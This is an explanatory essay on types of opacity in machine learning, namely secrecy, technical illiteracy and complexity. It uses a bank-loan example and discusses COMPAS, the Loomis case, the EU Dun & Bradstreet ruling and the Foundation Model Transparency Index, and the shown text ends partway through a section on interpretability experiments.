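# Kinds of opacity in machine learning systems

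## What opacity is and which kinds have been distinguished

A machine learning system is opaque to a person who cannot find out how or why it produced its output. Opaque systems are popularly called black boxes. The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the idea of opacity in his work on computer simulations, and others have since applied it to programs that diagnose patients, assess borrowers and filter scientific data.

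Specialists complain about opacity as much as the public does. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider who were considering using deep learning, a kind of machine learning, to sort particle collisions. The detector registers about 600 million collisions a second, and the sorting software keeps only 100 of them. Some physicists called the change a nightmare because nobody could reconstruct why the new software had discarded a particular collision. The physicists had the code and the training to read it, but most people who encounter such a system, for instance through a letter from a bank, have neither and need a different kind of help.

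### How a learned model works

Programmers write an ordinary program line by line. In machine learning, they write a program called a learner, which uses past cases to produce a model for handling new ones. A model that assigns each new case to one of a few classes is also called a classifier.

An invented example, loosely based on the loan-risk illustration in Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), is a bank with records of 200,000 past borrowers. Each record lists the borrower's features, which are numbers such as income, debts, age and years at the present address, and shows whether the borrower repaid the loan. From these records, the learner builds a classifier that takes a new applicant's features and returns "grant" or "refuse".

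The classifier multiplies features by numbers called weights and adds up the results. In a neural network, this happens in stages. One or more hidden layers, each a row of units, sit between the input and the output. Each unit adds up the weighted numbers from the previous stage and, in a common design, outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) explains that a network with more than one hidden layer usually counts as "deep".

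In a toy version, an applicant earns 3 and owes 2 (both in tens of thousands of euros) and has lived at her address for 1 year. One hidden unit computes 0.5 × 3 − 1.0 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = −0.3 and outputs zero because the result is negative. Another computes −0.4 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.7. The output stage doubles the second unit's result to get a risk of 1.4, and the bank refuses her because her risk is above 1. A reader might label the second unit "debt out of proportion to income" and be roughly right.

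Training set those weights, rather than anyone at the bank. It starts from random weights, runs data on past borrowers through the network, measures how far the outputs are from what happened, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. As Zednik points out, developers choose the type of model, the learning procedure and the data. They do not usually choose the final values of the weights, so they only partly determine how the system solves the problem. This is also the appeal of the method, because training can find solutions that no one would have thought of.

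The bank's real network has 400 features and two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, or about 1.4 million weights. At that size, guessing at labels for the units no longer helps much to explain the network.

### Four people and one refusal

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and four people want to know why. The applicant gets a letter that gives only the result, because the bank treats the model as a trade secret. The clerk who sent the letter can open the full technical description on the bank's network, but he never learned to read that sort of document. An outside auditor can read it and has the code and every weight, but working through this one refusal by hand would take her 486 days, at ten seconds a multiplication and eight hours a day. The engineer has software that does the calculations and can display any number inside the network. He can see that hidden unit 317 had a high value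 for this applicant, but he doesn't know what the unit represents.

The engineer also cannot reconstruct how training arrived at the weights that feed the unit. Neither he nor anyone else knows whether the model's output tracks people's ability to repay or something that was merely correlated with it in the old records.

The statement "the model is opaque" is incomplete because it leaves out who lacks knowledge, what they do not know, and when. Humphreys defines opacity relative to a knower and a time. Zednik concludes that no computing system is opaque in itself.

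The reference to time matters because a program can become opaque without any change to its code. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s that many businesses still rely on. As the last generation of COBOL programmers retires, companies are losing the people who can maintain the code.

What a person needs to know depends on their job. In Zednik's account, a teller must know what type of entry the income field takes and which output goes to the back office. An engineer must be able to identify and alter the variables that turn inputs into outputs. Even a complete list of weights may not be what anyone wants, since developers typically have one and are often the first to ask for an explanation.

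Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* distinguishes two levels at which opacity depends on the knower. Individuals differ in what they know and want to know, but whole populations of knowers, including humans, also share limits on how much information they can process and of what sort. The clerk's trouble is individual, since a colleague might not have it, whereas any human auditor with pencil and paper would face the 486 days. Opacity's dependence on the knower therefore doesn't make it a matter of taste or easy to cure.

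*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque in practice to users without the right abilities from systems that no human is in a position to understand. Herrera and Calderón (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*. They separate accidental opacity, which comes from things like poor documentation or institutional secrecy and which better practice can reduce, from "per se" opacity, which comes with the complexity of the model and which institutions have to manage.

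One could also reserve "opacity" for the hard cases. Beisbart (2026) describes a choice between using the word as an umbrella term for various difficulties and using it to name one specific problem that explains why people struggle. The umbrella term has the advantage of covering all four people at the bank, who are asking the same question. A narrower term would exclude some of them before anyone had looked at why they get no answer.

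### Burrell's three forms

Most later classifications start from an article that the social scientist Jenna Burrell published in 2016. She distinguished three forms of opacity:

- Secrecy: a company or a state deliberately withholds the information.
- Technical illiteracy: the reader lacks the skill to understand what is there to read.
- A third form, which comes from the way machine learning algorithms work at scale: the mathematics optimises over a very large number of dimensions at once, and this does not match how people reason and interpret. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a study of medical systems, calls it "cognitive mismatch".

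According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Burrell distinguished these forms of opacity because one has to recognise the form to choose technical or non-technical measures that could prevent harm. Mann and colleagues find regulation, education and explanation techniques among the measures proposed in her article and in similar work. In the bank example, a disclosure law would help the applicant, at least if she can read what she receives, and a training course would help the clerk. Neither would help the engineer, who already has the information and training they would provide.

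Burrell's third form of opacity seems to combine two problems. She writes of a mismatch with "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation". The auditor's problem is scale, since she understands each multiplication but there are too many for her to follow. The engineer lacks a semantic interpretation. A faster computer solves only the auditor's problem. Much of the later work consists of attempts to divide this third form.

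### The later taxonomies

The table lists five of these attempts alongside Burrell's forms. Creel wrote for scientists who build and use complex software. The philosopher Florian Boge (2022) and Søgaard (2024) focused on deep neural networks. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, start from the purposes of the people involved. Mann and colleagues wrote for the engineers who have to deal with opacity.

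| Taxonomy | Secrecy | Technical illiteracy | Burrell's third form | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creel | Set aside | Set aside | Lack of functional, structural or run transparency | Separates the algorithm, the code that realises it, and a single run on particular hardware and data |
| Boge | Not treated | Not treated | How-opacity, what-opacity | Separates the process of learning from what the network learned |
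| Facchini and Termine | Part of access opacity | Part of access opacity and of semantic opacity | Access opacity, semantic opacity | Link opacity: the model gives too little information about the phenomenon it models |
| Søgaard | Not treated | Not treated | Inference-opacity, training-opacity | A test of which properties of a network are enough to cause each |
| Mann and colleagues | Intentional concealment | Missing skills and background knowledge | Complexity, foreign representation | Missing tools, lacking resources, epistemic dependence, lost knowledge |

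The columns line up less neatly than a table suggests, because the authors use the same words for different things.

The word "access" is used in different senses. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) treats restrictions on access as a source of opacity that has nothing to do with the nature of the model, much like Burrell's secrecy. Facchini and Termine use the word more broadly, to mean being able to work out where an element of a system is and what role it plays. An auditor can therefore have every file and still lack access. They apply the idea separately to the training data, the learner and the finished model, since someone may understand any one of these without the others.

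The term "how-opacity" is more ambiguous. Boge uses it for opacity about the way training changes a network in response to data. Greif explains it as having no insight into how a model operates, which seems to describe the trained model instead. Herrera and Calderón are closer to Boge's meaning when they describe his two kinds as opacity of training and opacity of representation. Creel notes in a footnote that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides learning and the one that learning produces, and that her term "functional" covers both. The bank's engineer could know the first algorithm thoroughly and still be unable to explain unit 317.

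"Epistemic" usually refers to Humphreys's idea of opacity, which covers any relevant gap in a person's knowledge of a process. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* uses the word for one type of governance problem, in which a verification method that works in one domain, such as nuclear inspection, has no counterpart in AI.

Conversely, several terms can name nearly the same thing. Humphreys later used the term "representational opacity" for deep networks. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) connects his term with features that a machine constructs itself, which may represent quantities with no clear meaning to scientists in the field. "Semantic opacity", "foreign representation" and Boge's what-opacity all overlap substantially with this idea.

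There is a substantive disagreement about whether link opacity is a separate kind. Facchini and Termine hold that access, link and semantic opacity are logically independent, so that none is necessary or sufficient for another, although one can cause another. Mann and colleagues regard link opacity as a consequence of complexity combined with foreign representation and leave it out of their list of eight. The bank example gives some reason to side with Facchini and Termine. Suppose the bank used a four-line scorecard, with one line that takes off points for certain postcodes. Nothing in the scorecard is complex or foreign, and anyone can see how it produces a refusal, but it is still unclear whether a postcode has any bearing on repayment. Mann and colleagues themselves list learning more about the phenomenon as a way to deal with link opacity, which would make little sense if the problem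 lay wholly inside the model. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, also distinguishes the external problem of validating a model against the world from an internal problem about the inferences it makes.

### Eight sources and what to do about them

The list by Mann and colleagues is the most practical of the five because they suggest an action for every source of opacity. They sort the sources into three groups.

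Architectural sources of opacity lie in how the system works. One is complexity, which engineers can address by simplifying the model or by giving explanations that cover only the parts that matter in the context. Another is foreign representation, which means that the system stores information in a form, or with a content, that is strange to people. If a pattern inside the network matches a human concept, researchers can map one onto the other. Otherwise, they may have to coin a new concept or settle for an approximation. They can also build a system that avoids the problem from the start.

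Analytical sources of opacity are shortfalls in the skills, tools or resources of the person trying to understand the system. Missing skills can be addressed through education or through explanations that suit the audience. Missing tools have to be developed, and they are listed separately from skills because the auditor, for example, has all the expertise she needs but can't understand the system without software. Missing resources are too little time, money or computing power, and the remedy is either to find more or to use a model that needs less.

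The remaining three kinds are social. Epistemic dependence arises when people rely on colleagues whose work they cannot judge, as programmers do when they use someone else's code library. Mann and colleagues doubt that anyone can eliminate it in practice and recommend trustworthy institutions instead. Good documentation can prevent the second kind, lost knowledge, which has been a problem with COBOL. They list legal duties, open-source software, reverse engineering and whistle-blowing as remedies for the third, intentional concealment.

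Mann and colleagues also suggest an order of questions. The first is whether somebody is hiding the system. If not, the next is whether the relevant experts understand it. If they do, laypeople probably lack the skills, knowledge or tools to understand it. If they don't, the remaining causes are complexity, foreign representation or dependence on others. This order works fairly well for the bank example, but one pass through the questions finds only the first obstacle. Once the bank stops hiding the model, the applicant is in the same position as the clerk. Mann and colleagues present the scheme as a starting point that practitioners have yet to validate.

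### Are rule-based systems the standard of transparency?

In much technical writing, researchers assume that decision trees, lists of rules and simple weighted sums are transparent and that deep networks are not, and they judge a new system by how far it departs from the simple models. Facchini and Termine call this the received view and object that it treats opacity as an intrinsic property of a model.

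Facchini and Termine offer two counterexamples to the received view that deep networks are more opaque than symbolic models. Scientists who study human vision with computer models regard deep networks as more transparent than rule-based ones, because a network can show how a somewhat brain-like architecture, without symbols or rules, could carry out visual processes. And a molecular biologist who wants to know how certain mutations lead to a disease will find a decision tree and a deep network equally opaque, since neither reveals the mechanism. Facchini and Termine suspect that the received view is common because most researchers in explainable AI are computer scientists who want to understand a system's workings and check its reliability, and both tasks are easier with a small symbolic model.

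Mann and colleagues accept that opacity depends partly on the person, but they maintain that it also has an objective side and that a deep network is objectively more opaque than a hand-coded rule-based system.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because the counterexamples concern a different question. The biologist can follow the decision tree from input to output, but she complains that it teaches her nothing about the disease. Her complaint is about the link between model and world. The vision scientists are also asking what a model can teach them, in their case about the brain. If the same person looks at both systems and asks only how this input led to this output, a short list of rules is easier to follow than a network with 1.4 million weights. Much of that difference comes from the list's length, though. Mann and colleagues note that a decision tree also becomes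 hard to grasp when it has a great many nodes. Even a short list of rules doesn't help an applicant who isn't allowed to see it.

Facchini and Termine also criticize Burrell and Creel for concentrating on a system's inner structure. The criticism fits Creel, who says she is concerned only with opacity that troubles skilled users. It is less fair to Burrell, because two of her three forms of opacity are about people.

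### A loan model with four named concepts

If short rules in familiar words are easier to follow, the bank might try to rebuild its model around some. The new version takes the same 400 features, but it first works out four values between 0 and 1, and each has a name that a customer would recognise: steady income, payment history, debt burden and loan size. The decision then depends on those four values alone:

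score = 2 × steady income + 3 × payment history − 2 × debt burden − 1 × loan size

The bank grants the loan if the score is at least 1. Suppose the applicant gets 0.9 for steady income, 0.4 for payment history, 0.8 for debt burden and 0.5 for loan size. Her score is 1.8 + 1.2 − 1.6 − 0.5 = 0.9, so the bank refuses the loan. With 0.5 for payment history, she would have scored 1.2 and received the loan.

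This is a small case of explicit concept structure, which is a set of named, human-readable variables inside a system, with stated relations between them. Either the system's decisions pass through these variables, or someone uses the variables to describe the decisions. The bank can build the concepts in, so that every decision has to go through them. Or it can keep the old network and have an analyst describe its behaviour in terms of the four concepts. The network then computes as before, and the description may be wrong. Zednik draws a similar distinction in explainable AI between avoiding the black box problem and solving it after the fact.

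Even the built-in version leaves much unexplained. The component that turns 400 features into "payment history: 0.4" may be a network as large as the old one. Somebody also has to check that the number measures what a customer would understand by "payment history".

For each kind of opacity, the question is whether explicit concept structure would remove it. Opacity is always opacity to someone, so the answer depends on whether a particular person who did not know why the model refused the loan would know once the decision passed through named concepts. The answer may well differ between people. The same four values could give the auditor a calculation short enough to check but leave the engineer's question about the old records unanswered.

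## Opacity from secrecy

The applicant in the bank example doesn't know why the model rejected her application, because the bank won't tell her. Whoever holds the information can end this secrecy without any research by disclosing it, or someone with power over them can order them to.

### What a company can withhold

A bank can hide several things from an applicant:

- the fact that a model took the decision at all
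- the features, such as her years at the present address
- the threshold for a refusal, which was a risk of 1 in the toy version
- the weights and the code
- the records of past borrowers that went into training

What a rejected loan applicant can learn about the decision depends on which parts of the system the lender keeps secret. If she knows the features but not the threshold, she can't tell how close she came to approval. If she has the weights and the code but not the training records, she can recompute her own result but can't find out whether the past borrowers resembled her.

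The organisation that makes the decision may not know how the system works either. A bank that buys its scores from a credit agency may know little more about them than its customers do.

The usual legal means of keeping a system secret is the trade secret. Under the EU's definition, which the Court of Justice of the European Union set out in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), information is a trade secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Even a four-line scorecard can qualify, because the definition does not require complexity. Copyright can protect the software, and contracts can bar a company from talking about its suppliers. Often a company needs none of these to keep a system secret, because nothing obliges it to publish.

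### The reasons for secrecy and Pasquale's objection

Companies often defend secrecy by arguing that they have less reason to invest in research if rivals can copy the result. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, consider this defence for COMPAS, a score that courts in the United States use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, drew on years of sociological research. Rudin and her co-authors reply that the justice system doesn't need secrecy as an incentive, because machine learning methods produce models that predict equally well and academics have always been willing to work on the problem.

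That reply is harder to extend to large general-purpose models, because few volunteers could afford to build one. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes IBM's estimate that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build.

Companies also withhold information for security, since describing their defences in detail may help someone get past them. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off but think developers can disclose something useful with little risk. Eight of the 13 companies they assessed describe how they prevent theft of their models' weights. Anthropic and Google are among the eight, although both cite security as a reason for saying less on other subjects.

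Companies also worry about gaming, where people change their answers to get a better score without changing what the score is supposed to measure. Some features are open to this. The COMPAS questionnaire asks defendants how hard it is for them to find a job above the minimum wage, and anyone who knew how the answer was scored could give the more favorable one. Age carries no such risk because nobody can change it, and late payments carry little, because the bank benefits if borrowers start paying on time to improve their scores. The risk of gaming therefore justifies hiding particular features, but seldom a whole model.

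In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale argued that secrecy shields firms from regulation, since neither officials nor customers can challenge a practice they can't see. He distinguished real secrecy, such as locks and passwords, from legal secrecy, such as a duty of confidentiality, and from obfuscation, such as overwhelming an investigator with millions of pages. He called the result of all three opacity, which he defined as "remediable incomprehensibility".

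The word "remediable" makes this narrower than Humphreys's idea of opacity, because it suggests that somebody could make the system comprehensible and hasn't. That describes the applicant's position well, but not obviously that of the engineer, who has every file and still can't interpret unit 317.

Some of the incentives that Wan and colleagues identify fit Pasquale's objection. Copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to say little about their training data, and a company that reports its model's risks may make it easier for injured customers to sue. But silence can protect both an invention and a legal position, and an outsider usually can't tell which mattered more, so these incentives don't prove that any particular company is hiding misconduct.

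### COMPAS in court

COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from 1 to 10: misconduct before trial, any new crime, and a new violent crime.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerned a man who had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The state believed he had also driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three scales, and the trial judge mentioned the rating when he ruled out probation. Loomis argued that the use of the rating violated his right to due process, in part because Northpointe's secrecy prevented him from assessing its accuracy. His expert witness pointed out that the judge was no better informed and didn't even know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or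 California.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled 7–0 against Loomis, holding that judges may consider a COMPAS score if they observe certain limitations, and that other factors had independently supported his sentence. However, the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the developer said he hadn't designed COMPAS for sentencing. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported that the scores must carry warnings from then on. One concurring justice objected that the others had refused to let Northpointe file a brief, even though the company treats its algorithms as trade secrets.

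A warning may make a judge more cautious, but it doesn't supply the missing information. The trial judge said he had used the score only to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. If courts always use COMPAS that way, its secrecy does little harm, but the score also has little effect. When the score does change a decision, the defendant faces the problem that Loomis described.

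### Secrecy without complexity

Rudin and colleagues stress that COMPAS doesn't come from modern machine learning, and they treat its complexity and its proprietary status as separate faults. It uses 137 variables, and people must enter many of them by hand, so errors occur and are hard to find. Because it is proprietary, nobody outside the company can check the calculation. Some people have received wrong scores because of mistakes in their criminal records and had no way to correct them after the decision.

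According to Northpointe's documentation, the final step for the violence score is short:

raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

Northpointe hasn't published the weights, and its documentation lists which questions feed each of the last three values without giving the calculation.

Rudin and colleagues tested this formula on records from Broward County, Florida, looking at people with no known criminal history before their current arrest. For these people, the last three terms should be zero and the two ages are the same, so the score should fall in a straight line as age rises. Instead, the slope changed with age. Each additional year lowered the raw violence score by about 0.205 for people under 22 but by 0.025 for people over 48.

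The documentation therefore seems to be wrong about age, though nobody outside the company can confirm this. The records contained none of the 12 questions about work and education, so Rudin and colleagues had to assume that some people in the data had the lowest possible value on those questions.

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica concluded that COMPAS gave black defendants higher scores even when their criminal histories were similar, and this possibly mistaken conclusion spread. Their statistical analysis assumed that age had a linear effect, and Rudin and colleagues argue that the conclusion fails without that assumption. Northpointe also rejected the accusation, but using a different definition of fairness. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) lists the lack of independent guarantees of fairness or performance as one of the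 main problems with secret scores.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which Rudin also co-authored, compares the predictions of COMPAS, Northpointe's secret method, with those of rule lists. A rule list is a chain of if-then tests in which the first test that applies decides the case. The paper uses the Broward County data to compare how well each method predicts whether a person will reoffend within two years, and it counts a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a "yes".

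| Method | Mean accuracy over ten test sets | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Rule lists | 66.5% | 1.8 points |
| COMPAS | 66.0% | 1.9 points |

The half-point difference is much smaller than the variation between test sets, so the two are about equally accurate, and each was wrong about a third of the time. The rule lists had the advantage of training on data from the same county and on exactly this yes-or-no question. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that accuracy requires a secret formula with 137 inputs. The simple models in this line of research rely on age and counts of past crimes, and Rudin and colleagues say a judge could memorise them.

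The rule lists were open but still unfair. Like COMPAS, they wrongly predicted a new crime more often for black defendants than for white ones. Unlike with COMPAS, a defendant's lawyer could read the rules and argue about them.

Secrecy and complexity are thus independent. If a company bought one of these rule lists and kept it secret, defendants would know as little about it as they do about COMPAS. Anyone can download the weights of an open neural network, but they would still face the engineer's problem of working out how the weights produce its outputs.

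### Trade secrets against the right to an explanation

European law gives people a stronger claim to information than Loomis had. The case behind the Court of Justice's ruling began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy. She asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to know that an automated decision exists and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet invoked its trade secrets. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports that the agency wanted to protect the calculation logic and the exact sources of its data.

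The information Dun & Bradstreet did give CK made matters worse. The company said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that showed very good credit. In October 2019 an Austrian court found this disclosure insufficient, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling accepted it even though the company had added nothing. A court-appointed expert then proposed that CK should receive the formula, her value for each factor and the intervals within which different data are given the same value. The company would also have to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

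In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company doesn't have to disclose the full algorithm. It may be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

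The Court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access where it would endanger a trade secret. The Court found this rule incompatible with the GDPR because a state can't decide the outcome in advance.

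The ruling takes the final say over what is disclosed away from the company, but it doesn't guarantee that the applicant will see any particular item. The process is also slow. CK waited more than five years after her first victory for this ruling.

Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under an earlier judgment, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions can apply to the score itself if another company "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. In that case, an agency that sells scores to a bank can't avoid the rules by saying that the bank made the decision.

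The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure even if no one has complained. Since August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The company must also keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request, with some exceptions for open-source models. The public can therefore learn something about the data, and officials can examine technical details of the model, but these disclosures don't explain any individual decision.

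### How much AI developers disclose

Wan and colleagues measure secrecy among the companies that build foundation models, large models that many different products can use. Their index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use. Seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public material. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed in 89.4% of cases.

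The average in the 2025 edition was 40.69 points. IBM got 95, and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Companies say most about protections in products built on their models, followed by rules for users, and least about training data:

| Topic | Examples of what the index asks for | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Data properties | Size, languages and subject areas of the training data | 15% |
| Usage data | How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
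| Compute | Hardware, computation and energy used in training | 26% |
| Impact | Who uses the model and in which products | 29% |
| Acceptable use policy | Permitted uses and how the developer enforces the rules | 69% |
| Downstream mitigations | Protections in products built on the model | 75% |

Many companies don't adequately disclose how much their models' training data overlaps with the tests they report results on. A customer comparing scores therefore can't tell whether a model was trained on some of the test questions.

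The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in this edition. Some of the fall must come from changes to the measure, so it may overstate how much more secretive developers became within a year. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that this edition was the first to change the indicators. Only nine stayed the same and 55 were new, and the researchers deliberately made some of them stricter. The number of companies that submitted reports also fell from 14 to seven.

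In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computation and energy it had used for training. It stopped doing so in 2025, although its total score was among the highest. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and the new criteria probably don't account for all of such a large drop.

A developer may miss a point on the index because it lacks the information, not because it is withholding it. For example, a company that sells its model to other businesses may not know what their customers do with it. The index partly accounts for this by giving credit to developers who say they lack the information and name the party that has it.

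Developers can publish a model's weights and still keep its training data secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the recipe for its training data. But in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, IBM scored every point for the resources behind its model, so full disclosure is possible for at least one commercial developer. Companies that mainly serve other businesses score about five times as many points on these resources as the rest, so a developer's customers may affect how much it discloses.

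### Disclosure, auditors and tests from outside

Public disclosure is the most obvious remedy for secrecy, but a company can choose what to disclose and can describe its system incorrectly. CK received a flattering score even though she had been refused, and Northpointe's documentation seems to misdescribe the role of age. Readers who have only the company's account can't check whether it is accurate.

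A trusted auditor can check a secret model without revealing it to the public, an arrangement Pasquale recommended and called qualified transparency. The Court of Justice chose much the same solution when it sent disputed secrets to an authority or a court. An auditor with a bank's code and records could confirm that its model does what the bank claims. A rejected applicant would still have to take the auditor's word for it, and she might learn that the model is lawful without learning why it refused her. An audit's value also depends on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor may publish. Only five of the companies in the index by Wan and colleagues name the outside parties they hire to evaluate risks.

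Researchers can also test a system without the company's help. They might send the bank two invented applications that differ only in the postcode and compare the answers. With enough pairs, they could show that the postcode matters even if the bank denies using it. They would not learn whether the model reads the postcode directly or infers it from something else, and the bank could change the model after the test. A company may also threaten researchers with legal action, which is why the index covers developers' policies on good-faith testing.

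Outsiders couldn't run such paired tests on COMPAS because they had only a set of past scores and part of the information used to compute them. Rudin and colleagues point out that the missing information misleads analysts when it is correlated with a visible feature. If younger defendants tend to give answers about work that indicate higher risk, and those answers are missing from the data, an analyst reconstructing the model will attribute their effect to age.

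### Keeping named concepts secret

A model with an explicit concept structure can still be secret, because a company can withhold the list of concepts as easily as the weights. COMPAS passes its decisions through named values such as "history of violence", yet it remains the standard example of a secret score.

Northpointe had published an outline of its formula that named the terms, so Rudin and colleagues knew which ones should be zero for a person without a criminal record and could test the rest against the data. A partial disclosure about a model without named parts would have helped them much less.

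In the loan model with four named concepts, the applicant scored 0.9, short of the 1 she needed, partly because she had a low value for payment history (0.4) and a high one for debt burden (0.8).

If the bank's letter contains only the refusal, the four concepts do not help the applicant. If it names the concepts, she knows what the bank considers but not what went wrong. If it also gives her values for them, she can look for mistakes. Someone who has never missed a payment would have good reason to contest a 0.4 for payment history. The bank could also write that she would have got the loan with a debt burden of 0.75. This would tell her how close she came and what she might do about it, and it resembles the explanation the Court of Justice suggested.

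A letter that gives the smallest sufficient change for one concept reveals little of the bank's secret, but a letter that gives it for every concept discloses the whole final rule. Suppose the changes are steady income up by 0.05, payment history up by about 0.033, debt burden down by 0.05, or loan size down by 0.1. Each change closes the same gap, so a concept that needs half the change must have twice the weight. The applicant can work out that the weights are in the ratio 2 : 3 : 2 : 1, and then use her own values to find the threshold.

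The bank may not mind, since it can still hide the component that turns 400 features into the four values, which is probably harder to copy. That component could also use a postcode to calculate "payment history" without anyone outside the bank noticing. To check this, an auditor would need access to the component, or at least enough test cases to see whether changing the postcode changes the value.

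The bank could have explained its old network's refusals in a similar way, by changing one feature at a time until the network approved the application. But the network used 400 features, so the bank would have had to choose which changes to mention, and the applicant couldn't have judged whether the choice was fair. With only four concepts, the bank can list them all, and a regulator can require it to.

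## Opacity from lack of technical knowledge

Suppose the bank gives up its secrecy and publishes everything about its loan model. The applicant opens the files and finds this line:

`risk = w2 @ np.maximum(0, W1 @ x)`

A programmer would recognise the line as the entire toy network that refused the applicant. If she can't read it, she knows no more about why she was refused than she did when the bank kept the file secret.

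Burrell called this form of opacity technical illiteracy. Developers write code and model descriptions for other specialists, and most people never learn to read them. *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) considers her account narrow because it mainly concerns the ability to code. Someone who can program may still misunderstand a system's code or model description.

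### What a reader needs to know

A programmer may not know enough statistics to interpret a model's documented error rates. Suppose the documentation states that a lending model catches 80% of the applicants who would default and wrongly refuses 10% of those who would repay. If 1,000 people apply and 100 of them would default, the model refuses 80 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 who would repay. More than half of the 170 refused applicants would therefore have repaid, but the programmer might read the 80% figure as the chance that a refused applicant would have defaulted.

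Knowledge of the field in which a system is used is separate from technical knowledge, and can be useful even to someone who has no idea how the system works. A loan officer may know that self-employed people often report low profits in a year when they buy equipment, so a low income needn't mean trouble with repayment. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* gives the example of a security system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. An officer who checks the footage sees that there is no weapon and can stop the mistake from going further.

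An applicant also needs to know what she may contest. CK, for example, didn't need to read a formula to claim her right to an explanation from the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet.

These kinds of knowledge don't build on each other in a fixed order. A lawyer may know what a client can contest without understanding error rates, and the reverse may be true of the bank's engineer. Larsson and colleagues therefore define AI literacy more broadly, as the ability to evaluate AI critically, communicate and work with it, and use it as a tool. They report that researchers often treat basic digital skills as a precondition for AI literacy, but that programming may be unnecessary, depending on the audience. They cite a report for the European Parliament that distinguishes transparency for everyone from transparency for regulators' staff, outside forensic experts and researchers.

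Giving the same documents to different readers can show whether a system is opaque to someone because they lack technical knowledge. If an auditor understands a file that baffles a clerk, a course could remove the clerk's difficulty without any change to the model. If no reader understands the file, including experts, a course won't help.

### Experiments with simpler models

A bank could also give its readers something easier to read instead of training them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested how much this helps in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online.

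In the first experiment, 1,250 participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Most had help from a model that computed a weighted sum of either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. About half of the participants with each model saw its weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and the rest saw a black box. The models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour had to come mainly from how the models were displayed.

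Participants who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing what it would predict, so in this sense the simple display did reduce opacity. But they followed the model no more closely than participants who saw the eight-feature black box, although on average everyone would have done better by copying the model's predictions.

The model weighted bathrooms so heavily that it overpriced the last apartment, an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see that weight stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, even though seeing the weight could have alerted them to the problem. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American median, had the same result.

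In a third experiment, 1,000 people gave their own estimates before they saw the model, and the visible weights were no longer a disadvantage. The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. They tested this on another 800 people by showing some a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Among those who saw the warning, the visible weights no longer made a significant difference.

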